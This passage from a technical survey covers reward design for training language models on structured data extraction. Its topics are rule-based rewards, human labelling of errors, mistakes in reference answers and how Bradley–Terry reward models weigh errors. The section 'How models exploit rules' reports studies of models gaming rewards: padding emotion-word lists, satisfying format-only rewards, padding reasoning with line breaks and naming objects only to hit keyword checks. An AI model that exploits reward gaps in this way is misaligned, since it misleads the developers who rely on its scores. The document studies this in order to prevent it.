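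The team also tested whether the extracted triples helped other models answer questions when supplied along with the page text. The best trained model had a judged F1 of 33.2, lower than the 40.4 of a larger model that read each page directly. But its triples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%, while the larger model's triples raised it only to 82.7%. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did better with the larger model's triples, scoring 61.2% compared with 54.3%. Some of these differences could be noise because there were only 416 questions, but a higher judged F1 did not reliably lead to better answers.

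### Splitting the reward into parts

*EAGER* trains a model to find events in text, along with their participants and other details, called arguments. Its reward has six parts:

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if software can parse the output, otherwise 0 |
| Accuracy | F1 on six measures of events and arguments |
| Groundedness | share of extracted text that appears word for word in the document |
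| Over-generation | max(0, 1 − surplus items / reference items) |
| Coverage | number of items extracted relative to the reference, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Span precision | word overlap with the closest reference text, with a deduction for extra words |

The training code standardises each part of the reward within the group before summing them, so no part dominates just because its scores vary more. The developers wanted to discourage particular kinds of error, such as invented arguments, that a single F1 score does not distinguish.

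Four of the six parts (validity, groundedness, over-generation and coverage) do not check whether a value is right. An output could get full marks on all four with the correct number of items, each copied from the wrong place in the document. In the clinical trial, swapping the two arms' event counts would not lower these four scores, because both numbers appear in the report, but it could lower the accuracy and span scores.

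With all six parts of the reward, F1 averaged 30.79 across seven datasets, compared with 27.36 for a two-part reward using only accuracy and validity. About two-thirds of this gain came from one news dataset, M2E2, where the score rose from 30.2 to 46.1. The average gain on the other six was about 1.4 points. The result also depended on a sampling change that puts a different set of irrelevant event types in the prompt for each output in a group, so that the rewards vary more. Without this change, the six-part reward averaged 22.54 and the two-part reward 23.56, so splitting the reward was not enough by itself to improve extraction.

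Adding parts to the reward also changed the mix of errors. In each version the team tried, extra arguments fell by between 2,086 and 3,917, and missing arguments rose by between 430 and 2,422. The groundedness part caused the largest rise in missing arguments, presumably because a model can avoid unsupported text by extracting less. The model trained with the six-part reward made fewer errors overall but missed 956 more arguments. It would suit somebody compiling a list of confirmed incidents, but somebody screening reports for rare side effects might prefer the original model.

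### The case for rules

Rules take little compute and give repeatable scores, and a developer can trace any reward back to the fields that produced it. When the rule is an exact match on individual fields, a policy cannot raise its score by writing longer or more confident answers, as it might with a learned judge.

The best-known argument for rules comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on training its reasoning models. For mathematics, coding and logic, the company used only rules, which scored the correctness of the final answer and its format. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining such models takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. With rules alone, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests,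 which have no answer to check. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that longer training with them could lead to hacking.

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and the goal is to find it. Extraction is similar in that an output matching a correct reference in every field won't distort any downstream analysis. Under exact match, no output with an error can score higher than that one. A learned judge doesn't guarantee this, since it might give its highest score to a wrong output. Rules are weak at ranking imperfect outputs, but this matters less as errors become rarer. On this view, a developer with good references should train for accuracy, which would remove harmful and harmless errors alike.

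This argument is strong when models are already close to perfect, but weaker at the levels reported here. *EAGER* reports an average F1 of about 31, and valid outputs from Extract-0 score about 0.64 on a lenient metric. Most groups at that level probably contain no perfect output, so what the policy learns depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. The argument also assumes that the reference is correct and that the rule accepts every right answer, and neither is always true.

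### How models exploit rules

Models can also hack rule-based rewards by exploiting whatever the rules leave unchecked. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts with a reward that scored only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account. Many developers include a format reward in a total, though few would use one alone, and the validity gate produced most of Extract-0's improvement in the same way.

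Rules that check content can also have gaps. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a piece of media and is rewarded for matching the reference words. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each gave the model another chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. The developers added length penalties, one of which multiplies the reward by the ratio of reference words to output words. An extraction reward that measured recall without precision would encourage the same behaviour.

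A fix to the reward sometimes needs its own correction. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts and reconstruct the tables behind them, rewards longer reasoning, so its developers had to add a rule giving zero to outputs padded with more than five line breaks in a row. They warn that hacking usually appears early in training and can cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovers.

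Yao and colleagues also tested whether a richer rule would reduce hacking. For safety-related questions about images, they added a reward for mentioning things in the image, checked by keyword matching. The share of outputs that an evaluating model classed as hacking rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, because a policy could name objects without using them in its answer. When they had a vision-language model judge whether answers about charts were grounded in the image, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in it. However, the two experiments used different tasks as well as different checks, and the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, both supplied the chart reward and evaluated the outputs. Some of the fall could therefore come from the policy learning what that model rewards.

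## Getting people to label extraction quality

Before developers can use a learned judge, they need people to label some outputs, to train the judge or to test its scores. People often disagree even about whether a value is correct. If the judge has to separate errors that cause problems downstream from harmless ones, the labels must also record that difference.

### Label formats and their costs

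Annotators can label an output in at least five ways. The table shows each one applied to two misreadings from the clinical trial example. Reading 12 treatment events as 13 changed the panel's decision, and reading 24 control events as 25 did not.

| Format | 12 read as 13 | 24 read as 25 | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | the trial report |
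| Severity grade | major | major or minor, depending on the guidelines | the report and a description of the analysis |
| Error span | "13" highlighted | "25" highlighted | the report |
| Pairwise preference | worse output | better output | the report, both outputs and a description of the analysis |
| Label after the result | decision changed | decision unchanged | the correct data and the result of the analysis |

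The simplest labels are "correct" and "incorrect." In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) added a "partially correct" grade when they checked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. An output with the right average but no range was partially correct, whether or not anybody would use the range. Checking an output takes less time than extracting the data by hand. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025), people took an average of 36 minutes to extract the data from a health study and 13 minutes to review a model's extraction.

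Severity grades can reflect downstream impact if the guidelines define them that way. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, graded the errors that three models made on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. They called an error in outcome data major if it could change the results of a meta-analysis, and minor if that was unlikely, as with rounding. But their definition lists any wrong number of events as major, so both misreadings in the table would get the same grade.

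To label error spans, annotators highlight the words that are wrong and choose a category for each error. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, paid crowd workers about $500 per 1,000 outputs to do this, and each output took roughly two minutes. Those outputs were about 118 words long, and checking values against a full trial report would take longer. Unlike a single grade for the whole output, spans show where each error is. In extraction, a separate label for each field gives much of the same information.

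In a pairwise comparison, the annotator doesn't have to put a number on the difference between two outputs. A single choice records only which output the annotator prefers, though many choices together can reveal more. The annotator also has to know that the panel uses a significance threshold in order to prefer the output with 25 over the one with 13.

In the last format, labelers wait until the downstream result is known. The best evidence for it comes from a study of shopping advice, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. For one chatbot, the model gave its ratings straight after the conversation. For the other, it gave them after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people used the chatbots to choose products, rated the advice out of 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their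 requirements, and rated the advice again. The average ratings were close at first, at 3.74 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second, but after people learned the outcome they were 2.65 and 3.71.

That gap may be wider than it would be in extraction, because a sales chatbot can talk a customer into a bad purchase. The same timing is easier to arrange in extraction, since a program can run the analysis once with the extracted values and once with the correct ones. Nobody then has to guess whether extracting 13 instead of 12 matters. But somebody still has to supply the correct values, and the label applies only to the analysis the program ran.

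### Several right answers and unclear questions

Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) matched 186 Czech and Slovak claims with relevant texts. For each claim and text, two of eight non-expert annotators highlighted the smallest part of the text that supported or refuted the claim. The two sets of highlights had an average word-overlap F1 of 48 out of 100. If a text supports a claim in two places and each annotator highlights a different one, they score zero even though both are right.

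The annotation software may also have had an effect. One set of highlights came from a custom program and the other from Label Studio, a widely available tool, and every model in the study agreed better with the Label Studio set. Two models scored 55 and 56 against it, above the agreement between people, though only on texts for which they gave valid output. These two models may only highlight text in a similar way to one set of annotators, so their scores don't show that they are better than people at finding evidence.

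Annotators may also understand a field differently. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items about how well studies report their statistical methods. On 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, the models' average agreement with experts varied widely between items and was only about 10% on one. Random answers would agree about half the time, so the models probably interpreted that item consistently but differently from the experts.

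The team then rewrote the checklist. They replaced vague terms, split items that asked two things at once, and removed conditional follow-up questions. Agreement between models and experts rose, even after correcting for chance, but the team compared the models' answers to the new items with the experts' answers to the old ones. Clearer wording therefore helped models match existing labels, but the result doesn't show whether experts would agree more with each other.

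Incomplete field definitions cause the same problem in extraction. In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues (2025) extracted 51 features from breast cancer reports. A trained annotator and GPT-4o often disagreed on the size of the whole tumour and on the closest margin, the shortest distance from the tumour to the edge of the removed tissue. Different sections of a report sometimes gave different values, and the study's data dictionary did not explain which to use or how to handle open-ended values such as "<1mm". More careful annotators would not solve this, because these fields have no single correct value without a rule for choosing one.

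### How well people agree about errors

Kasner and colleagues had crowd workers and language models mark errors in texts that other models had written from data such as weather forecasts. Of 230 workers who took a qualifying test, 50 passed. The researchers then judged a sample of the models' annotations. Those they considered correct, including some from a second task on spotting propaganda, overlapped with the human annotations by only 24%, or 51% if the researchers ignored the error category.

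This made the researchers doubt the human labels, so they checked 108 of those too. Only 45% were fully correct, about the same as for the models. Another 16% marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Careless workers explain only part of this, because the researchers also disagreed with each other. When seven of them annotated the same 12 texts using their own guidelines, the average F1 between them was 0.44.

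Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, got even lower agreement on one-sentence hotel summaries for a travel website. They paid almost £800, including pilot studies, for 124 workers to check 496 summaries against the hotel descriptions, with two workers on each. The F1 between the two sets of labels was 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones. Ignoring the type of error raised these scores to 0.34 and 0.28. Only 24% of workers passed the attention checks, even though they were offered a bonus for passing.

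Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the highlighted spans and found no error in 32. False flags were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported. A trial report is much longer than a hotel description, so annotators checking extracted data could easily make the same mistake.

Agreement looks better when people check one extracted value at a time. Oami and colleagues report that two reviewers agreed on whether an outcome value contained an error in 76% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores above because they also count cases where both reviewers accepted a value. They also don't measure agreement on whether an error was major or minor.

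### Missing values and unknown uses

Models often leave out information that the document contains. In Oami and colleagues' study, omissions accounted for 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data under the standard prompt, depending on the model, while invented values accounted for at most 10%. Sercombe and colleagues found that the most common error was answering "not specified" for something the study did report. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), more than 90% of what a model extracted was right, but it found less than a quarter of the information it was supposed to extract.

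Omissions are also harder to label. If a model writes 30 detainees, an annotator can find the sentence about detainees and see that it says 3. If the model leaves the field blank, the annotator has to search the whole document, including its tables, before accepting the blank. A fixed schema at least makes an empty field visible, but a list of six side effects that should have seven can look complete, and an annotator marking error spans has nothing to highlight. Kasner and colleagues therefore recommend combining span annotation with other methods where omissions matter.

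None of these studies measured whether annotators overlook omissions more often than false values. If they do, their labels will make blanks look safer than they are, and a judge trained on those labels would probably reward the policy for leaving difficult fields empty.

Annotators also rarely know what will happen to the data. The hotel study shows how much this can hide. The experts graded the same 60 spans by their likely effect on the business:

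| Business impact | Meaning | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| None | no actual error | 32 |
| Low | customers unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium | customers might complain, but not ask for compensation | 13 |
| High | customers likely to ask for compensation, or a serious risk to reputation | 2 |

Only 2 of the 28 real errors received the highest grade. The crowd workers had classified errors as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Of these, incorrect statements most often had a high impact, but the categories could not distinguish a complaint from a claim for compensation. Knowing the field doesn't guarantee agreement either. Clinicians who graded errors in speech transcripts reached a kappa of only 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

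Telling annotators about the analysis would help with some errors, such as swapped trial arms. It would help less with a mix-up between 12 and 13 events, because few people could see without a calculation that one extra event moves the upper limit of the interval past 1. For errors like this, developers would do better to have people establish the correct value and let a program calculate the error's impact.

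### Errors in the reference answers

Reference answers are labels too, and people make mistakes in them, such as the "paktya" spellings in the press-release dataset. Strick van Linschoten (2026), in *Is this data actually good, or does it just look good?*, describes checking the province column and finding 38 different values, though Afghanistan has 34 provinces. The problems fell into three groups:

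- Misspellings had a clear answer, and a lookup table could correct them.
- Vague regions needed a decision. A release might mention only "southern Afghanistan", and the repaired record has "unknown" instead of a guess such as Kandahar.
- Entries such as "khost;paktya" and "??" had no obvious correct value.

The repaired dataset keeps the original column and adds two more, one for the cleaned value and one for what changed, so later users can review each decision. Developers can also leave the reference answers unchanged and account for spelling differences in the reward. The code in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* converts known variants to one spelling before comparing values. Its list of valid provinces comes from outside the dataset, because a list taken from the reference answers would include their mistakes.

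Some releases in this dataset describe several incidents, and each incident has a separate record. The same text can therefore have several reference answers, and a model that correctly extracts one incident scores badly if the reference describes another.

Comparisons between models and people show how often the human answer is wrong. Sercombe and colleagues tested their model on ten studies from each of two systematic reviews. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a trained annotator on 83 pathology reports, and a physician settled their disagreements.

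| Documents | Model and human agreed | Model right, human wrong | Share of disagreements the model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of substance use | 91.5% of fields | 3.3% | about 38% |
| Studies of wellbeing programmes | 89.3% | 1.2% | about 11% |
| Pathology reports | 91.8% | 4.3% | 53% |

In all of those cases, a reward based on the uncorrected human answers would penalise the model for a correct answer. These cases are a small share of all fields but a large share of the fields where the model would be penalised. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining disagreements with the reference is likely to come from errors in the reference.

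Having two people extract everything reduces such errors, but it is slow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) used a reference dataset of 536 papers that had taken about a year to produce. Two reviewers read each paper, agreed on 74% of their entries on average, and passed every disagreement to a third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each processed all the papers for under $10. Cinar and colleagues suggest using the two models to find likely mistakes in the reference, by rechecking the human answer wherever the models agree with each other but not with it.

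### Repairing references and the errors that remain

Balasubramanian and colleagues built their reference by having a physician settle disagreements between a human annotator and GPT-4o. The two agreed on 3,884 of 4,232 values, which the team accepted without further checks, so the physician had to review only the other 348, about 8%. The physician saw these as pairs in random order, without knowing which value came from the person, and could choose either or enter a third. The physician chose GPT-4o's value in 184 cases, the annotator's in 154 and neither in 10.

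The split between GPT-4o and the annotator is uncertain. The physician could ask another copy of GPT-4o for help, which might have favoured GPT-4o's answers. The team also automatically kept the annotator's value in 23 cases where the scanned text seemed faulty, which would have favoured the annotator.

Replacing the physician with a model would be cheaper but may not work. The model in *Expediting data extraction* caught only 2 of 39 errors that researchers had planted in extracted data. Newer models may do better, and developers can test this by planting errors themselves.

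Checking only the disagreements also misses any mistake that the annotator and GPT-4o both made, so those mistakes went into the reference as correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that people and language models work so differently that they would share errors mainly by chance. The annotator was wrong on 4.6% of values and GPT-4o on 3.9%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 of the 4,232 values, and not always in the same way.

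However, errors tend to occur on the same difficult fields. The results from Vivekanantha and colleagues allow a rough test with two models. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. If these errors were independent, we would expect both models to be wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15. Two language models probably share more weaknesses than a model and a person do. Some of the 15 may also be mistakes in the reference, since the grader had also approved the reference answers and knew which answers came from the models. Still, in the pathology study, most of the cases where the physician rejected both the person's answer and the model's involved tumour size or closest margin, the two fields with unclear definitions.

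A judge trained on such a reference would learn to accept the shared errors, and a test against the same reference would not reveal them. Developers can estimate how many of the agreed values are wrong by checking a random sample. If an expert checked 200 of the 3,884 and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1.5%, which still allows for up to 58 wrong values.

### When costly errors are rare

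Even fairly accurate annotators produce poor labels for rare errors. Suppose, using made-up rates, that they check 1,000 outputs, of which 2% contain a costly error. They catch 80% of the costly errors and wrongly flag 5% of the other outputs.

There are 20 outputs with costly errors, and the annotators flag 16 of them. They also flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Of the 65 outputs labelled "costly", only 16 really are, or about a quarter. In general, if p is the share of outputs with a costly error, s the share of those that annotators catch and f the share of other outputs that they wrongly flag, then

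share of "costly" labels that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The labels look much better by other measures. Annotators label 94.7% of all outputs correctly, and only 4 of the 935 outputs they pass contain a costly error. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that most of the "costly" labels are wrong. Checking the 1,000 outputs would take about 217 hours at the 13 minutes per study that Sercombe and colleagues measured. It would yield 16 correctly labelled costly errors.

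| Procedure, for 1,000 outputs | Correct "costly" labels | False "costly" labels | Share right | Costly errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per output | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| Two annotators, both must flag | 13 | 2 | 84% | 7 |
| One annotator, outputs chosen so that 20% have costly errors | 160 | 40 | 80% | 40 |

Counting an error only when two annotators flag it removes most of the false flags, but it doubles the work and misses more of the errors that matter downstream. The calculation assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently. If both struggle to find the same fact in a long report, they will both flag it, and requiring two flags will remove fewer false ones.

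Developers could instead have an expert recheck only the 65 flagged outputs, which would take about 14 hours at the same speed. This would remove most of the 49 false labels but would not catch the 4 costly errors the annotators missed.

Choosing outputs that are more likely to contain costly errors helps because it raises p. Developers could pick outputs on which several models disagree, though this would miss errors that the models share. They could also change a value in a correct record, such as from 12 to 13, and rerun the analysis, which gives a reliable label without an annotator. But planted errors may not resemble the ones the policy makes. Both methods make costly errors more common in the labelled sample than in normal use, so a judge trained on it will overestimate their likelihood unless developers correct for the difference.

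## What a judge can learn from those labels

When an annotator picks the better of two extractions, the label doesn't record how much better it is. A reward model trained on many such choices gives each output a score, and GRPO uses the size of the differences between scores. In the standard method, those differences depend on how consistently annotators prefer one output to another, which can be a poor measure of how much harm an error does downstream.

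### From choices to scores

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output y for a document x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability

P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y)) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores, g = r(x, y) − r(x, y′):

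P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = σ(g)

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means annotators split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer y, and a gap of 3 means 95% do.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product of such terms, and taking the negative logarithm gives a sum to minimise:

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

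where y⁺ is the output the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out.

Now suppose many annotators compare the same two outputs and a share p of them prefer the first. The average loss is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g). Its slope is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, which means

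g = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first output.

### What the choices leave open

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the choices cannot determine a constant added to every score for a document, because adding it leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged. The unknown constant does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. But a score of 2 on one trial report and 1 on another is no evidence that the first extraction is better.

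Comparisons also can't rank outputs that they don't connect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators who compare poems with poems and code with code, which leaves no basis for comparing a poem with code. Annotators of extractions normally compare two outputs for the same document, so their choices don't determine whether an error in one trial is worse than an error in another.

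Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce all the choices, for instance if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest in KL divergence to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often.

In practice, most datasets contain only one choice per pair, so p equals 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that neural networks usually avoid this because they give similar outputs similar scores, which in effect pools the choices on similar pairs. The learned gap then depends heavily on which pairs the network scores similarly. It would probably pool reading 12 as 13 with reading 24 as 25, since both are errors of one in an event count.

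### Visible errors and costly errors

Suppose annotators compare a correct extraction of the clinical trial with each of two flawed ones. One flawed output misspells the drug's name, which has no effect on the analysis. The other records 12 events as 13, which reverses the panel's decision. Annotators who notice an error always choose the correct output, and the rest guess. If a share q of annotators notice the error, then on average a share q + (1 − q)/2 choose the correct output.

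| Error | Annotators who notice | Prefer the correct output | Fitted gap | Impact (events per 100 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name misspelt | 90% | 95% | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 | 0 |
| 12 read as 13 | 40% | 70% | ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 | 12 |

The reward model penalises the typo about 3.5 times as much as the wrong count. The calculation of the gap doesn't use the impact, so more comparisons would only make the estimates of 2.94 and 0.85 more precise.

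In a GRPO group of these three outputs, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.02, the misspelt one −1.36 and the one with the wrong count +0.34, so training would reinforce the wrong count, which is the error that changes the panel's decision.

Asking annotators to compare the two flawed outputs with each other would help a little. If they notice each error independently of the other, 36% would see both, and those of them who know about the analysis would choose the misspelt output. But 54% would see only the typo and choose the output with the wrong count. Including those who guess, 57% would choose that output.

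The percentages in this example are invented, but an experiment with chatbot data shows the same dependence on consistency. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models on human comparisons after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as they swapped more labels, although the responses had not changed. One model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped. In real data, annotators also disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes, so an error in a complicated trial report would tend to get a smaller gap than the same error in a simple one.

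Economists have studied a related distinction between how much better an option is and how easy it is to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use a model in which the probability of choosing x over y depends on

(value of x − value of y) / d(x, y)

where d measures how dissimilar the options are. Two phone plans with nearly the same monthly fee are easy to compare, but a plan with a higher fee and cheaper data requires a trade-off. In experiments on such plans, lotteries and delayed payments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. If a similar formula holds for extraction errors, a reward model learns the whole fraction. An error ten times as costly as a typo would get a smaller gap if it were more than ten times as hard to judge. Shubatt and Yang's participants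 could see all the relevant facts, however, whereas an annotator may never find the right table.

### Whether comparisons can reveal strength

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the problem lies in the kind of data developers collect. Ordinal data record which response is better, and cardinal data also record by how much. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model the developer would most prefer.

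The proof also applies to extraction. Suppose two policies differ on two documents. Policy 1 gets an event count right in trial A but misspells a drug in trial B, while policy 2 gets the count wrong and spells the drug correctly. One developer cares more about the count, and another cares more about the spelling. Both agree on which output is better for each document, so they produce identical comparisons. Any algorithm that learns from these comparisons must then choose the same policy for both developers, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

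The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The goal is to satisfy a single developer, so there is no need to combine different people's preferences.
- The developer can rank any two models consistently, and the ranking obeys the standard axioms under which a model's value is a sum over prompts.
- Each comparison is between two definite responses to the same prompt, and the label follows the developer's preference without noise.
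- The algorithm has to succeed for every possible preference and every set of models that training could reach.

The last assumption makes this a worst-case result. If training could reach a policy that was right on every document, both developers would prefer it and ordinal data would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that trade-offs occur. When they trained a chatbot directly on preferences, the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it started, even though the overall loss fell.

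The assumption about noise also matters, because Bradley–Terry infers the strength of a preference from noise in annotators' choices. Choice rates would reveal how important a difference is only if annotators chose the better output more often when the difference mattered more. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everybody would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everybody would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The choice rates would be almost the same, even though the medical advice matters far more.

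Kaufmann and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary comparisons. They tested Bradley–Terry on synthetic data with known values and measured the correlation between the true and predicted differences in value between items. It was 0.53 even when the simulated annotators always chose the better item, so that choice rates carried no information about preference strength. The model presumably inferred strength from how items with related features ranked against each other. With their own method, which also uses response times and treats faster choices as stronger preferences, the correlation rose to 0.67.

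This is good evidence that comparisons can reveal something about strength, at least when one smooth function determines all the values. But the simulations had no errors that were both important and hard to see. Using response times would probably make such errors a bigger problem in extraction, since annotators can reject an obvious typo in seconds.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better one. Training then fits the gap between the two responses' scores to the stated amount w by minimising (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

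In a small test where labellers could also compare whole models, this method picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In full training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting the responses by what people would pay widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. The payment-trained model did worse on questions of style. It had improved on the important cases and become somewhat worse on the rest, which is a trade-off that a developer of an extraction model would want. But people can only put a price on errors that they notice and whose consequences they understand, so few annotators would offer much to change 13 to 12.

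### Severity grades and preference margins

Severity grades are easier to collect than a price for each error, but someone has to convert them into numbers. In machine translation, a common scheme counts a major error as five minor ones. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human translation evaluation, left out the "critical" grade used in many such schemes, because its definition often depends on the context. Extraction has the same difficulty, since a wrong event count can be critical in one meta-analysis and irrelevant in another.

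*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the reward values assigned to each severity grade matter. A learned judge marked errors in each translation, and every word received a reward according to its grade. The table shows the scores of English-to-French translations on COMET22, a separate learned metric. The model scored 86.01 before reinforcement learning.

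| Correct / minor / major / critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / −1 / −1 (ignores severity) | 85.87 |
| 0 / −1 / −5 / −25 (standard weights) | 85.97 |
| 8 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 87.17 |
| −1 / −2 / −4 / −8 | 85.90 |

The standard weights were barely better than ignoring severity. Ramos and colleagues think the 8/4/2/1 scale worked because its steps are gradual. However, the scale in the last row has equally gradual steps and did no better than the standard weights, so the gain may come from making every reward positive. Either way, weights that reflect how serious each error is may not be the best for training.

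A grade can also record how much better one output is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the gap g, giving the loss −log σ(g − m), with m = 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The gap then has to exceed the margin before the loss becomes small. In the example above, putting a margin of 3 on every comparison between the correct output and the one with the wrong count would raise that gap from 0.85 to 3.29, above the typo's 2.94.

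Margins can therefore correct the order of the two errors only if whoever sets them already knows which error is costly. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the margins by intuition. Their alternative learns both the scores and the boundaries between grades from the data. On 448 test pairs of chatbot responses, it predicted the annotators' grade exactly in 29.7% of cases and to within one level in 72.5%. A model trained with fixed margins reached 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to its scores.

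This method learns how strongly annotators said they preferred an output, so if they graded typos harshly, it would learn to penalise typos heavily. Annotators may also mean different things by "significantly better". *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that when each person has an unknown threshold for a grade, recovering even the order of the items takes many ratings from each person.

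### Weighting the loss by cost

Another option is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that reflects its cost. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the weight 1 + λc, where c is the cost of a failure. With λ = 2 and c = 25 for a collision, a collision counts 51 times as much as an example with c = 0.

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives a reason to weight comparisons by how much they matter. The ordinary loss makes the largest correction on pairs where the model gives the observed choice a low probability, even if the choice matters little. If the model gives the observed choice 8% on a trivial pair and 50% on an important one, the trivial pair gets nearly twice the correction (0.92 against 0.50). The paper therefore weights each pair by the true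 difference in reward, which a program can calculate exactly for the problems the paper studies.

However, the weights matter only when the reward model cannot fit all the data and has to give up accuracy on some pairs. If every comparison of a pair has weight w, the slope of the loss becomes w(σ(g) − p), which is still zero at σ(g) = p. A model flexible enough to fit all the data would therefore give the wrong count the same gap of 0.85 as before.

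To change the gap itself, developers would have to give more weight to the choices that favour the correct output. A weight of w adds ln w to the gap, so raising it from 0.85 to 2.94 takes a weight of about 8. Choosing the weight again requires knowing which output is correct and how serious the error is. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) combines weights with margins and sets both from differences between patients' treatment records and outcomes, so annotators don't have to guess them.

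### Rubrics and instructions about use

A rubric moves the decision about importance from the annotators to whoever writes the criteria. An expert might give "both event counts match the report" a weight of 5 and "the drug's name is spelt correctly" a weight of 0. The judge then only has to check each criterion, and the typo no longer outweighs the wrong count. But under the first criterion, misreading 12 as 13 gets the same penalty as misreading 24 as 25, as it did with field weights. A criterion such as "the confidence interval stays on the same side of 1" would distinguish the two errors, but the judge would have to know the correct counts and do the calculation.

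Developers can also include the purpose of the data in the judge's prompt. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that what makes an output good depends on the application, so a reward model built for one organisation may not suit another. For the clinical trial, developers might explain that the counts go into a risk ratio and that the panel requires a significant benefit.

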